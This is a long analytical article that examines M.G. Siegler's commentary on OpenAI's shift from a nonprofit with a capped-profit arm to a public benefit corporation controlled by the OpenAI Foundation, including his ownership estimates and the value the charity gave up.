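# M.G. Siegler on OpenAI's nonprofit structure and its for-profit restructuring

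## What did OpenAI change, and who is the commentator?

M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and longtime venture investor, believes that OpenAI's start as a nonprofit caused much of its later trouble. In December 2024, OpenAI set out a plan to leave that structure. Siegler called the move "messy, complicated, conflicted, and yet necessary" in *Being for the Benefit of OpenAI*.

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. It spent most of 2025 trying to turn that arm into a company that could issue ordinary shares to investors. It completed the change on 28 October 2025, and the charity still appoints the company's directors. OpenAI proposed two different plans during the process, which are easy to confuse because both relied on the same kind of company.

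### Siegler and Spyglass

According to *M.G. Siegler*, his profile at GV, Siegler worked as a web developer from 2005, then reported on startups for VentureBeat and TechCrunch, and then helped found CrunchFund, an early-stage investment fund. He next joined GV, then called Google Ventures, which is the venture arm of Google's parent company. Gruber (2013), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, quoted Siegler's announcement that he was joining as a general partner, about 19 months after he gave up reporting for "writing checks".

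He later returned to writing, from London, with Spyglass, which is part blog, part column and part newsletter. In its launch post, *In From the Cold*, he called himself "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes" and admitted that his years in venture capital had left him with things he still could not talk about. Spyglass' *About* page describes him as "a long-time technology investor and writer". He discloses no stake in OpenAI on either page, and his GV profile does not name OpenAI among his investments. His most relevant tie is probably to Google, which competes directly with OpenAI and whose venture arm employed him.

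Siegler has followed this story closely. His running index of Spyglass posts, *Microsoft & OpenAI*, starts with Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI in March 2024 and reaches the completed restructuring in October 2025, with dozens of entries in between. He writes as an investor would, comparing OpenAI with a "normal" startup, whose founders and backers all own shares. *OpenAI's Messy Metamorphosis*, from September 2024, listed the ways OpenAI differed, including that neither its main backer, Microsoft, nor its chief executive, Sam Altman, held any equity.

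### The charity and its capped-profit arm

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described a research organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers, Musk and Altman among them, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Both numbers turned out badly wrong. By the count that OpenAI (2024) gave nine years later, cash donations came to $137 million, plus discounts and credits for cloud computing. Meanwhile the researchers had concluded that better AI would need ever more computing power. By 2019 they put the cost of building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at around $10 billion. (OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

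The nonprofit seemed unlikely to raise that much in donations, so in March 2019 it created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round, where returns were capped at 100 times the investment, could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's portion of OpenAI's profits eventually came to $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. The nonprofit's claim would therefore be worth a great deal only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. The founders had that scale in mind, and expected, if they succeeded, to create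 "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe investors and staff.

The 100x cap applied only to that first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor and expected them to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in the summer of 2019, was not part of the first round. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, collects what came out afterwards. In 2021 Altman said the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investments. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI has never acknowledged. If the reports are right, the caps would double in under four years, and the nonprofit's right to everything above them would have been losing value even without a restructuring.

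The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary. Investors signed papers, headed by a large purple box, accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter (its statement of principles) came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

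### Why investors wanted shares

Under this arrangement, investors held a profit share, a contractual right to part of OpenAI's future profits. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* calls these rights Profit Participation Units and describes them as a sort of hybrid of stock and bond. Microsoft had the largest profit share. As Siegler restates the terms in *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, Microsoft was to receive 75 percent of profits until it had recouped its investment, and 49 percent after that. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, so OpenAI would have had to earn more than $17 billion in profit before Microsoft broke even.

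An ordinary share is a piece of the company itself. This differs most from a share of profits when investors value a business highly but it loses money. If the market values such a business at $300 billion, one percent of its shares is worth $3 billion today, and the holder can usually sell for close to that. One percent of its profits pays nothing this year, and its value depends on guesses about when profits will arrive and how soon the holder will hit the cap. A share has no cap, normally carries a vote, and is what people buy when a company lists on a stock exchange. However, when the company issues new shares to new investors, each existing holder's percentage falls. This dilution need not affect a fixed percentage of profits.

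No formula converts these profit rights into shares, so the parties had to negotiate the conversion. A right to 75 percent of profits for a time and 49 percent afterward does not translate into 49 percent of the shares, and the nonprofit's right to everything above the caps is even harder to express as a percentage.

### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published its case for changing its structure. It wrote that investors were willing to provide the money it now needed, but that at such a scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and OpenAI said it would become "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

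A PBC is a for-profit company whose founding documents name a public purpose, and whose directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. The obligation is fairly loose because, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out, the board decides how to weigh these interests. The form also doesn't specify who appoints the board, so a charity, venture funds or the founders can control a PBC.

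The December plan marked a sharp break on that question, although OpenAI did not put it bluntly. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI presented the nonprofit's existing role as a limitation, saying the old structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit". *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the conversion, says the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise says the plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business.

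### Why two states had a say

If the directors of an ordinary company sell its assets too cheaply, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, so American states have their attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, supervise charities. OpenAI's beneficiary was humanity as a whole, which could not sue on its own behalf, so oversight fell to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

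The California attorney general's office had begun asking questions before OpenAI published its plan. The Markup (2025) obtained a letter of 6 December 2024 in which deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin asked how OpenAI meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. He cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". The nonprofit's most valuable assets were its control of the company and its right to profits above the caps. If it gave up either for less than it was worth, private investors would gain property that the law reserves for a public purpose. Siegler called the change necessary, but in the same post he noted that a nonprofit makes promises to the public, and that OpenAI would have to alter or even break those promises to become a for-profit.

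### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit arm after all. The arm would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would also be a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025). Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Siegler's *Not a Normal Company* describes this as OpenAI abruptly giving up its attempt to "invert" its structure into a for-profit with a nonprofit arm.

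OpenAI kept the rest of the December plan, which would give investors ordinary stock and remove the caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. He conceded to reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a fully normal company, but he thought the new structure was good enough to do it (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Taylor would not yet say how much of the company the nonprofit would own.

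*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced on 28 October that OpenAI had completed its recapitalization, which exchanged old profit rights for new shares. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection that day and that California's, Rob Bonta, said he would not oppose the deal in court. Both had first required OpenAI to agree to conditions. After the deal, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

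The Foundation owns only 26 percent of the PBC but controls it through special rights that no other shareholder has. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. This is weaker control than the nonprofit had before 2025, when its board managed the business directly. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the deal, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly everyone voting on whether to dismiss the PBC's directors would be voting on themselves.

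## Why did Siegler want the nonprofit structure to go?

Siegler made his case in three posts between August and December 2024, while OpenAI was still working out how to leave its old structure. He thought the promises OpenAI made in 2015 no longer fit the company it had become, and he traced most of its later troubles to them.

### The founders who left

In August 2024, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman went on leave. In *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*, Siegler looked up the eleven people named in OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement. They were Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote it, seven other founding members, and the co-chairs, Altman and Musk. By his count, only Altman and Wojciech Zaremba were still working at OpenAI.

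Siegler explained the departures by arguing that the founders had signed up for a mission opposed to business, and OpenAI had then become a business that needed billions of dollars. He granted that most companies change as they grow, but said most don't start with such strict and idealistic commitments. He also pointed out that several of those who left were pursuing OpenAI's original goal elsewhere. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, sounded to him a lot like OpenAI's first mission statement, and others had gone to Anthropic, which he said grew out of the same tension.

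The head count is weaker evidence than it looks, mostly because of when people left. By Siegler's dates, five of the eleven had gone by the end of 2018, and a sixth, Pamela Vagata, probably stayed less than a year. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until March 2019, so all six left while it was purely a charity. (One of them, Andrej Karpathy, returned in 2023 for just under a year.) Siegler suggested that the early years were hard, perhaps because the mission had no room for business. His account therefore blames the lack of a business for the early departures and the creation of one for the later departures. Both explanations could be true, but a theory that includes both could fit almost any departure.

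Siegler put more weight on the recent exits. Of the six founders who had stayed or returned, four had left within months: Karpathy, Sutskever, Schulman and Brockman. He noted that Brockman might come back, and others did not count him as gone. Fortune (2024) relayed a count of three remaining founders. Brockman returned that November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024).

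Schulman said he was leaving to do hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he also left Anthropic after five months, and joined a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief. People are often polite about an employer when they leave, so his statement is weak evidence of his motive. Still, it is the most direct evidence there is, and it counts against Siegler's reading.

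Siegler mentioned other causes himself. Some founders may have burned out, and others had grown rich from secondary sales, in which staff sell their stakes to outside investors. He also noted that Anthropic had a similar group of investors to OpenAI's. People who moved there were hardly avoiding commerce, and may have objected to OpenAI's leaders or to its particular choices. He didn't say how many founders usually remain at an ordinary startup after nine years, so it is hard to tell how much of the turnover needs a special explanation.

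The nonprofit form also helped attract these people. A normal startup might have kept its founders longer, but it might never have hired them. In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* (November 2023), Ben Thompson recalls that he suspected early on that OpenAI chose charity status largely to attract idealistic researchers, since it could not match the data that Google and Facebook held. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, some early employees turned down higher salaries at large technology companies because they believed in the mission.

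### The firing of Sam Altman

Siegler's September post, *OpenAI's Messy Metamorphosis*, responded to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon had told The New York Times that comings and goings were "pretty common" and that the attention on OpenAI magnified them. Siegler replied by listing things most startups don't have. OpenAI had a main backer and a chief executive without equity, and a co-founder who had sued it twice (Musk's suit failed in May 2026 because he had filed too late, PBS reported). Its main backer also competed with it for customers.

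Siegler thought the largest part of the turmoil at OpenAI came from the company having started as one thing and become another. He attributed some of the rest to the excitement about AI and to Altman's history with Musk. He was also alarmed that 80 percent of OpenAI's 1,700 employees had joined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but that worry didn't come from the nonprofit, since any startup with a hit product hires quickly.

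Siegler's boldest claim was that Altman's firing in November 2023 would not have happened at a startup with a normal structure. He was sure of this, though he admitted that the merits of the firing were still unclear. The nonprofit's directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, threatened to move him and most of the staff to Microsoft, and within days the board took him back.

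Siegler didn't say why, but his list of oddities suggests the reason. At a normal startup, the founders and main investors usually hold shares, votes and board seats, and they lose money if a firing wrecks the company. OpenAI's independent directors held no stake and owed their duty to the mission. Microsoft had committed billions but had no vote, and Altman had no shares to defend himself with. Thompson had once worried that a chief executive without a financial stake would have too little restraining him, and was struck that the same arrangement had cost Altman his job.

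The claim is too strong if taken literally, because ordinary startups also lose chief executives to unhappy boards and investors, as Uber did in 2017. It is more plausible that few ordinary boards would fire a chief executive at the height of the company's success without first telling its largest backer.

The firing was probably not a fight between mission and commerce either, although Thompson quoted an early account in The Atlantic that described it as a struggle between people eager to sell products and people afraid of the technology. The law firm WilmerHale investigated afterwards, and OpenAI published the firm's main findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it and the directors had acted in haste without hearing his side. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board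 After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm ruled out worries about unsafe products, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances as the cause. If WilmerHale was right, the directors fired Altman because they distrusted him, which could happen at any company. The nonprofit structure mattered because it let them act on that distrust without asking anyone who stood to lose money.

OpenAI had publicized the board's power to fire Altman. "The board can fire me," Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023. "I think that's important." On this view, the firing was a safeguard working as intended, and Siegler counted one of the structure's purposes as a defect. Thompson took the same view of the board's duty in Stratechery, though he had little sympathy for the directors. He wrote that they had no obligation to make money, so if they believed Altman was not serving the mission, they were doing their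 job.

The safeguard then failed, and Thompson's explanation of why is the best support for Siegler's position. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft already had a licence to its technology and was ready to hire its staff. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not withstand the consequences. Thompson concluded that only a for-profit company could have had the capital to be independent.

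Not for Private Gain (2025), the campaign's April open letter to the two attorneys general, argued instead for strengthening the board. Its signatories, who included former OpenAI staff, law professors and Nobel laureates, wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, better information from management, and a majority of directors with no personal interest in the business. Siegler doesn't consider this option in his August and September posts.

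### The case that money forced the change

By late December OpenAI had published its plan, which Siegler read as "for-profit or bust, perhaps quite literally". In that post he called the shift necessary, but conceded that OpenAI would have to alter or break promises and that the move had "some real bait-and-switch vibes". The rest of the post is behind a paywall, so his reasons for calling the shift necessary have to come from his other writing, where they are mostly about money.

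In August he had predicted that OpenAI would need a major new source of cash, and named SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, as the last resort. SoftBank led a $40 billion round the following March. He contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which expected its next AI model to take at least ten times the computing power to train but could pay for it with profits from its other businesses. When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, Siegler wrote that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, and that it finally had "actual equity for sale".

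OpenAI's finances support Siegler's view of how much money it needed. In *The Art of the OpenAI Deal*, he quoted figures obtained by The New York Times that put OpenAI's 2024 sales at about $3.7 billion and its loss at roughly $5 billion. At that rate, all the cash donations OpenAI had ever raised would have covered about ten days of losses.

Investors had also explicitly demanded a new structure. OpenAI had warned earlier backers that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and few people would invest tens of billions of dollars on those terms. According to Understanding AI, the $6.6 billion raised in autumn 2024 would turn into debt if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years; SoftBank, which pledged $30 billion of the later $40 billion round, could cut that by $10 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of 2025. OpenAI also told a court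 that it was at a disadvantage in hiring, because every significant competitor could offer staff conventional shares.

The argument is strongest from the nonprofit's point of view. If OpenAI ran out of money and fell behind its competitors, controlling it would give the nonprofit little influence over how anyone developed AGI, and there would be no profits above the caps to collect. The nonprofit could then serve its mission better by holding a smaller claim on a well-funded company.

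Investors put in billions while the old structure was still in place, so these terms don't show that it made fundraising impossible. OpenAI had also agreed to the deadlines it later cited as pressure. The open letter's signatories wanted the attorneys general to ask whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what the board knew at the time.

### Whether the charity had to give up its rights

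Not for Private Gain accepted that OpenAI's structure might have limitations. Investors had complained that the capital structure was too complicated, and in particular that profit caps were unfamiliar. The signatories' main point was that ordinary shares and nonprofit control are separate matters. A company can replace capped profit rights with shares and still have a charity appoint its directors, so simplifying the shares doesn't require removing the charity.

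OpenAI wrote in its December plan that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose. The rule existed to prevent the board from favouring investors at the expense of that purpose.

The signatories also denied that competitive advantage was reason enough. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and its Charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close first and start helping it. OpenAI could respond that the world would be better off if it won the race, but the signatories argued that its legal duty to the public set it apart from its rivals, and that the plan would remove that duty. The shares the nonprofit would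 receive only replaced its existing financial interest. OpenAI had put no price on the nonprofit's control, and the signatories thought no price would be enough. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

Siegler could reasonably reply that investors had reason to dislike the nonprofit's control as well as the caps, because they had seen a board with no financial stake fire the chief executive without warning. But if that worry had been decisive, they should have pulled out in May 2025, when OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge. In *OpenAI Attempts to Have Their For-Profit Cake and Eat It Too*, Siegler expected them to stay because the business was growing so well. He wrote that "nobody knows" whether OpenAI could raise "trillions" with the nonprofit still in control.

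By May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the nonprofit still appointed its directors. So the December plan went further than investors required. Siegler was probably right that OpenAI needed to sell ordinary shares, but it did not need to end nonprofit control to do so.

It is harder to judge how much more the charity could have held out for. It kept a weaker form of control, and Not For Private Gain counts its right to profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI among the losses. Siegler thought the cap was silly from the start. But OpenAI never tried to raise money on this scale by offering new investors ordinary shares while letting the charity keep some version of its claim on extraordinary profits, so nobody knows whether investors would have refused.

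Siegler's concession about broken promises is also larger than he made it sound. He treated them mainly as a source of bad press and legal trouble, and in August he had described them as flags planted at the outset, before OpenAI knew what it would become. But Altman was still making them in May 2023, when ChatGPT was on the market and Microsoft had committed billions. He told Congress that month that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and cited both nonprofit control and the profit caps. The signatories of the open letter asked what had changed by September 2024 to make these safeguards obstacles. Part of the answer is probably that the board used its power in November 2023, which showed everyone with money in OpenAI that it could.

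## How did he estimate who would own OpenAI, and was he right?

OpenAI and its backers had to negotiate how much of the new company each would own, because Microsoft's profit share (75 percent at first, 49 percent later) did not convert into a set number of shares. Siegler guessed that Microsoft would own about 33 percent and the nonprofit about 25 percent.

Siegler says he made this estimate around October 2024, a year before OpenAI published the real numbers. The evidence for it comes from his later restatements, which were also written well before those numbers came out. He gave the 25 percent figure in a passage from January 2025 and the 33 percent figure in a post that May.

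### A third for Microsoft and a quarter for the charity

In May 2025, Siegler suggested that OpenAI might treat Microsoft's profit share like a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at a later funding round. A normal note states its conversion terms, but Microsoft's contract had no terms that clear. He therefore started from the 49 percent and considered what would lower the figure or keep it from falling.

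To Siegler, a 33 percent stake for Microsoft "seemed like the sweet spot". Antitrust concerns lowered his estimate. A 49 percent stake would be just short of a majority, and in *OpenAI & Microsoft Agree to Agree, Tentatively*, he doubted that Microsoft, the world's second-biggest company, would want to be seen as that close to controlling the largest AI company. But Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it when OpenAI had few other options, and OpenAI couldn't convert without its approval, so Microsoft could refuse any stake it thought too small.

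These are good reasons to expect something well below 49 percent and well above what a venture fund usually gets. They don't favour 33 percent over 30 or 38, and Siegler himself called the result "quick-and-dirty math". In May 2025, *Big Tech's Big Stakes in Big AI* gave a range instead, putting Microsoft's likely stake at roughly 25 to 33 percent.

He gave less reasoning for the nonprofit's 25 percent, which he called a "total guess", but it was close to what the press was reporting. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, written soon after OpenAI's autumn 2024 funding round, cited reports that the company planned to give the charity a stake worth about $37.5 billion, or about 24 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time. According to Transformer, valuation experts could not tell whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, because OpenAI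 had not disclosed exactly what it owned.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. Siegler had more or less predicted the bid in *Elon Musk Shoves Another Chaos Wrench in OpenAI's Gears*. Musk had been seeking an auction to establish the nonprofit's value, and Siegler had pointed out a month earlier that an auction would let Musk bid.

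Musk bid $97.4 billion for only the charity's part of OpenAI. The price looked strange to many people because the whole company was worth $157 billion at its last round and was reportedly about to raise money at $300 billion. Siegler used his 25 percent estimate to work out that the charity's part might be worth about $39 billion at the lower valuation and $75 billion at the higher one. Musk's bid exceeded even the higher figure by $22.4 billion. Siegler also calculated that the bid implied the charity should own 32.5 percent of OpenAI if the company was worth $300 billion, or 62 percent if it was worth $157 billion.

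Siegler thought Musk was trying to set a minimum price for the nonprofit with his $97.4 billion bid. OpenAI's plan at that point required the company to compensate the nonprofit for what the nonprofit gave up, and the nonprofit's board had to weigh whether the compensation was fair. After the bid, the board would have to explain why if it accepted less from OpenAI. OpenAI could match the bid by becoming more valuable or by giving the nonprofit a larger percentage, which would leave less for everyone else. If the nonprofit got 25 percent, OpenAI would have had to be worth about $390 billion for that stake to match the bid.

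Siegler joked that he was only playing a lawyer on the internet, but Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA, reached much the same view. She said on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that Musk's bid set "kind of a floor for valuation purposes". She thought the board had to consider unsolicited offers because OpenAI had announced that it would pay the nonprofit for its interest. In her view, the board could reject Musk's bid because of its effect on the charity's purpose, or because it doubted he was credible, but only after analysing the offer.

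OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid that week. Musk's group had told a court that it would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped the conversion, and Siegler thought this made the intention "pretty clear". He argued that the offer might still affect the valuation despite the rejection.

He had more trouble with comments by Ari Emanuel, an entertainment executive in Musk's group. Emanuel said they wanted to buy the charity's majority share of the business, "call it 51%", and that OpenAI was offering the charity $30 billion. If the share is 51 percent, the group's $97.4 billion bid values the whole company at about $191 billion, while OpenAI's offer values it at about $59 billion, far below the valuation at which investors had just bought in. Siegler could not tell whether Emanuel had inside information or was simply "not fully in command of the facts".

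It is hard to say whether the floor had any effect. In September 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the charity's stake would exceed $100 billion, just above Musk's bid, and the final figure was about $130 billion. However, OpenAI's valuation had risen to $500 billion by then, so Siegler's original 25 percent would have come to $125 billion even without Musk's bid. Musk had also bid for a stake that he believed came with control of OpenAI, but after May 2025 the nonprofit was keeping control, so it was no longer selling what he had bid for.

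### The final percentages

When the deal closed, Microsoft disclosed that it owned roughly 27 percent of the new company counting all owners, or 32.5 percent excluding OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Siegler was amused that Microsoft had bothered to include the second number, and wrote that it proved his guess was "spot-on". OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent.

The two Microsoft figures differ because of dilution. If OpenAI had 100 shares before the recent rounds and Microsoft owned 32.5 of them, issuing about 20 new shares to others would cut Microsoft's stake to 27 percent. If the Foundation was diluted equally, its 26 percent of the 120 shares is about 31 shares, so it would have owned about 31 percent before those rounds.

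| | Siegler's guess | Before recent funding | At closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 32.5% | about 27% |
| Nonprofit | 25% | about 31% (inferred) | 26% |

Siegler's estimate of Microsoft's stake was almost exactly right before the new money came in, and his estimate of the nonprofit's stake was almost exactly right afterward, but they weren't both right at either point. The "spot-on" description uses the stakes before the new money, when his estimate for the nonprofit was about six points too low.

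The earlier basis is fairer for a guess made in 2024, before SoftBank's large investment. But Siegler mixed the two bases in September 2025, when he added Microsoft's 33 percent and the nonprofit's 25 percent to a reported 12 percent for SoftBank and got 70 percent. SoftBank's shares were among those that would dilute the other two stakes, so 33 percent was too high for Microsoft in a total that included SoftBank.

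Reports from that month support the inferred 31 percent. PYMNTS relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Microsoft and the nonprofit would each get 30 percent, and Siegler updated his post to quote The Information, which reported about a third each. His best forecast for the nonprofit was probably an aside in May 2025 that its stake might be "close to Microsoft's amount". In September he went back to 25 percent and took a report that the stake would "exceed 20 percent" as a sign that he was on track.

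He still deserves credit for his estimate of Microsoft's stake. The only profit percentages in the contract were 75 and 49, and he came within a percentage point of the actual figure by considering what each side would accept. But this was one guess about one negotiation, so we can't infer much from it about how reliable the method would be elsewhere.

In early 2026, after OpenAI raised another $110 billion, Siegler estimated in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 23 percent. The same dilution would reduce the Foundation's stake to about 22 percent.

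### Was the profit cap silly?

Siegler paid much less attention to what the charity was giving up in return for its shares. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the profit caps, he wrote that removing the cap on profits "that the non-profit would potentially earn one day (lol)" seemed straightforward, because the whole structure "was silly to begin with".

That gets the cap backwards. The cap limited what investors could earn, and the nonprofit was to receive the excess. Siegler may have been writing loosely, since the same post calls OpenAI as a whole a "$300B non-profit". But a reader would think the nonprofit was escaping a limit when it was losing its claim on profits above the cap.

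The "(lol)" points to a better argument, that the charity gave up little of value if OpenAI was never likely to earn enough to reach the caps. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the restructuring closely, answered this in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so he asked why anyone would fight to remove them unless investors now saw a real chance of reaching them. Investors also disliked the caps for being complicated, so this isn't conclusive. But if the caps were a serious obstacle to investors, they must have been worth something to the charity.

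The highest estimate of the loss came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He put it above $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others. He relied on Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps allowed investors about $272 billion in total. He also assumed that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits pass $1 trillion, nearly all of which would have gone to the charity.

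That second assumption matters a great deal, because the caps were worth more to the charity the more OpenAI's value depended on a small chance of enormous success. Suppose OpenAI was certain to be worth $500 billion, its valuation at the time of the deal. Investors would take the first $272 billion and the charity the remaining $228 billion, so swapping that for a $130 billion stake would cost the charity $98 billion. Now suppose OpenAI had a one in ten chance of being worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value would still be $500 billion, but investors would collect their $272 billion only one time in ten, or about $27 billion on average. The charity's claim would then be worth about $473 billion, and the swap would cost it more than $340 billion.

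Levine's total is also uncertain. Mowshowitz thought it was low even at the time, and OpenAI has raised a lot of money since. If the caps also rose by 20 percent a year, as the press reported, investors would have been entitled to more and the charity to less.

OpenAI's tax filing suggests a smaller loss. It listed no "controlled entities", a term from the tax code, and Chan Loui told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit was entitled to no more than half of future profits. Half of $500 billion is $250 billion, so the charity would then have given up at most $120 billion, before any payment for weaker control. A limit of half is hard to reconcile with Brockman's 2019 promise that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. Perhaps the filing didn't account for profits far above the caps.

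Lovely also calculated a more extreme case, in which OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion based on the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than one percent of that, and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. With 27 percent of the shares, Microsoft would get more than $8 trillion. Mowshowitz called the calculation "deeply silly" as a basis for valuing the company, and he was probably right, but OpenAI had designed the caps for roughly that kind of outcome.

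Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares. His most practical objection was that this gave OpenAI no reason to lift the caps on earlier investments, since it had already spent that money or could keep it. The earlier investors had put in their money on the old terms, and they gained the most from the change.

OpenAI replied that the charity did well. Taylor wrote that the $130 billion stake made it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever, and that the stake would grow with the company. OpenAI added that the board had taken advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously.

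The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together leave the Foundation "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI had not said how many shares the warrant covers. Lovely cited a report in The Information that the warrant could bring in "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached $5 trillion.

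The warrant restores part of the charity's old claim to the gains if OpenAI is extremely successful, but it takes effect only at a much higher valuation than the old claim did. At a value of $2 trillion, the old terms would have given the charity about $1.7 trillion, if Levine's total is right. The new terms would give it 26 percent, or $520 billion, less any further dilution, and the warrant would add nothing.

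A first valuation of the warrant appeared in December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth $26.8 billion. Those rights are almost certainly the warrant. Their value would cover about a tenth of the loss in Mowshowitz's lower estimate, or more than a quarter of the $98 billion in the cautious case.

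Siegler saw that OpenAI was using the size of the stake to persuade people, and in September 2025 he described the $100 billion announcement as "clearly PR meant to sway those states". He also thought the statement that the nonprofit would be the best-funded ever was "probably not wrong". But he didn't compare the stake with the claim it replaced, either in that post or in the one he wrote when the deal closed.

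## Who shaped the outcome, and does the mission survive it?

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and it risked losing some of SoftBank's money if it took too long. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also have sued to stop the restructuring. Siegler followed the two investors closely and wrote much less about the attorneys general, who did more to decide what became of the charity.

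### Microsoft and SoftBank

By June 2025 the talks with Microsoft were going badly. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*, Siegler quoted a report that OpenAI's executives had discussed a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review their contract. Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give. The two companies were also fighting over Windsurf, a coding startup OpenAI was buying for $3 billion. Microsoft sold a rival coding tool and had access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, so OpenAI wanted to keep it from getting Windsurf's technology.

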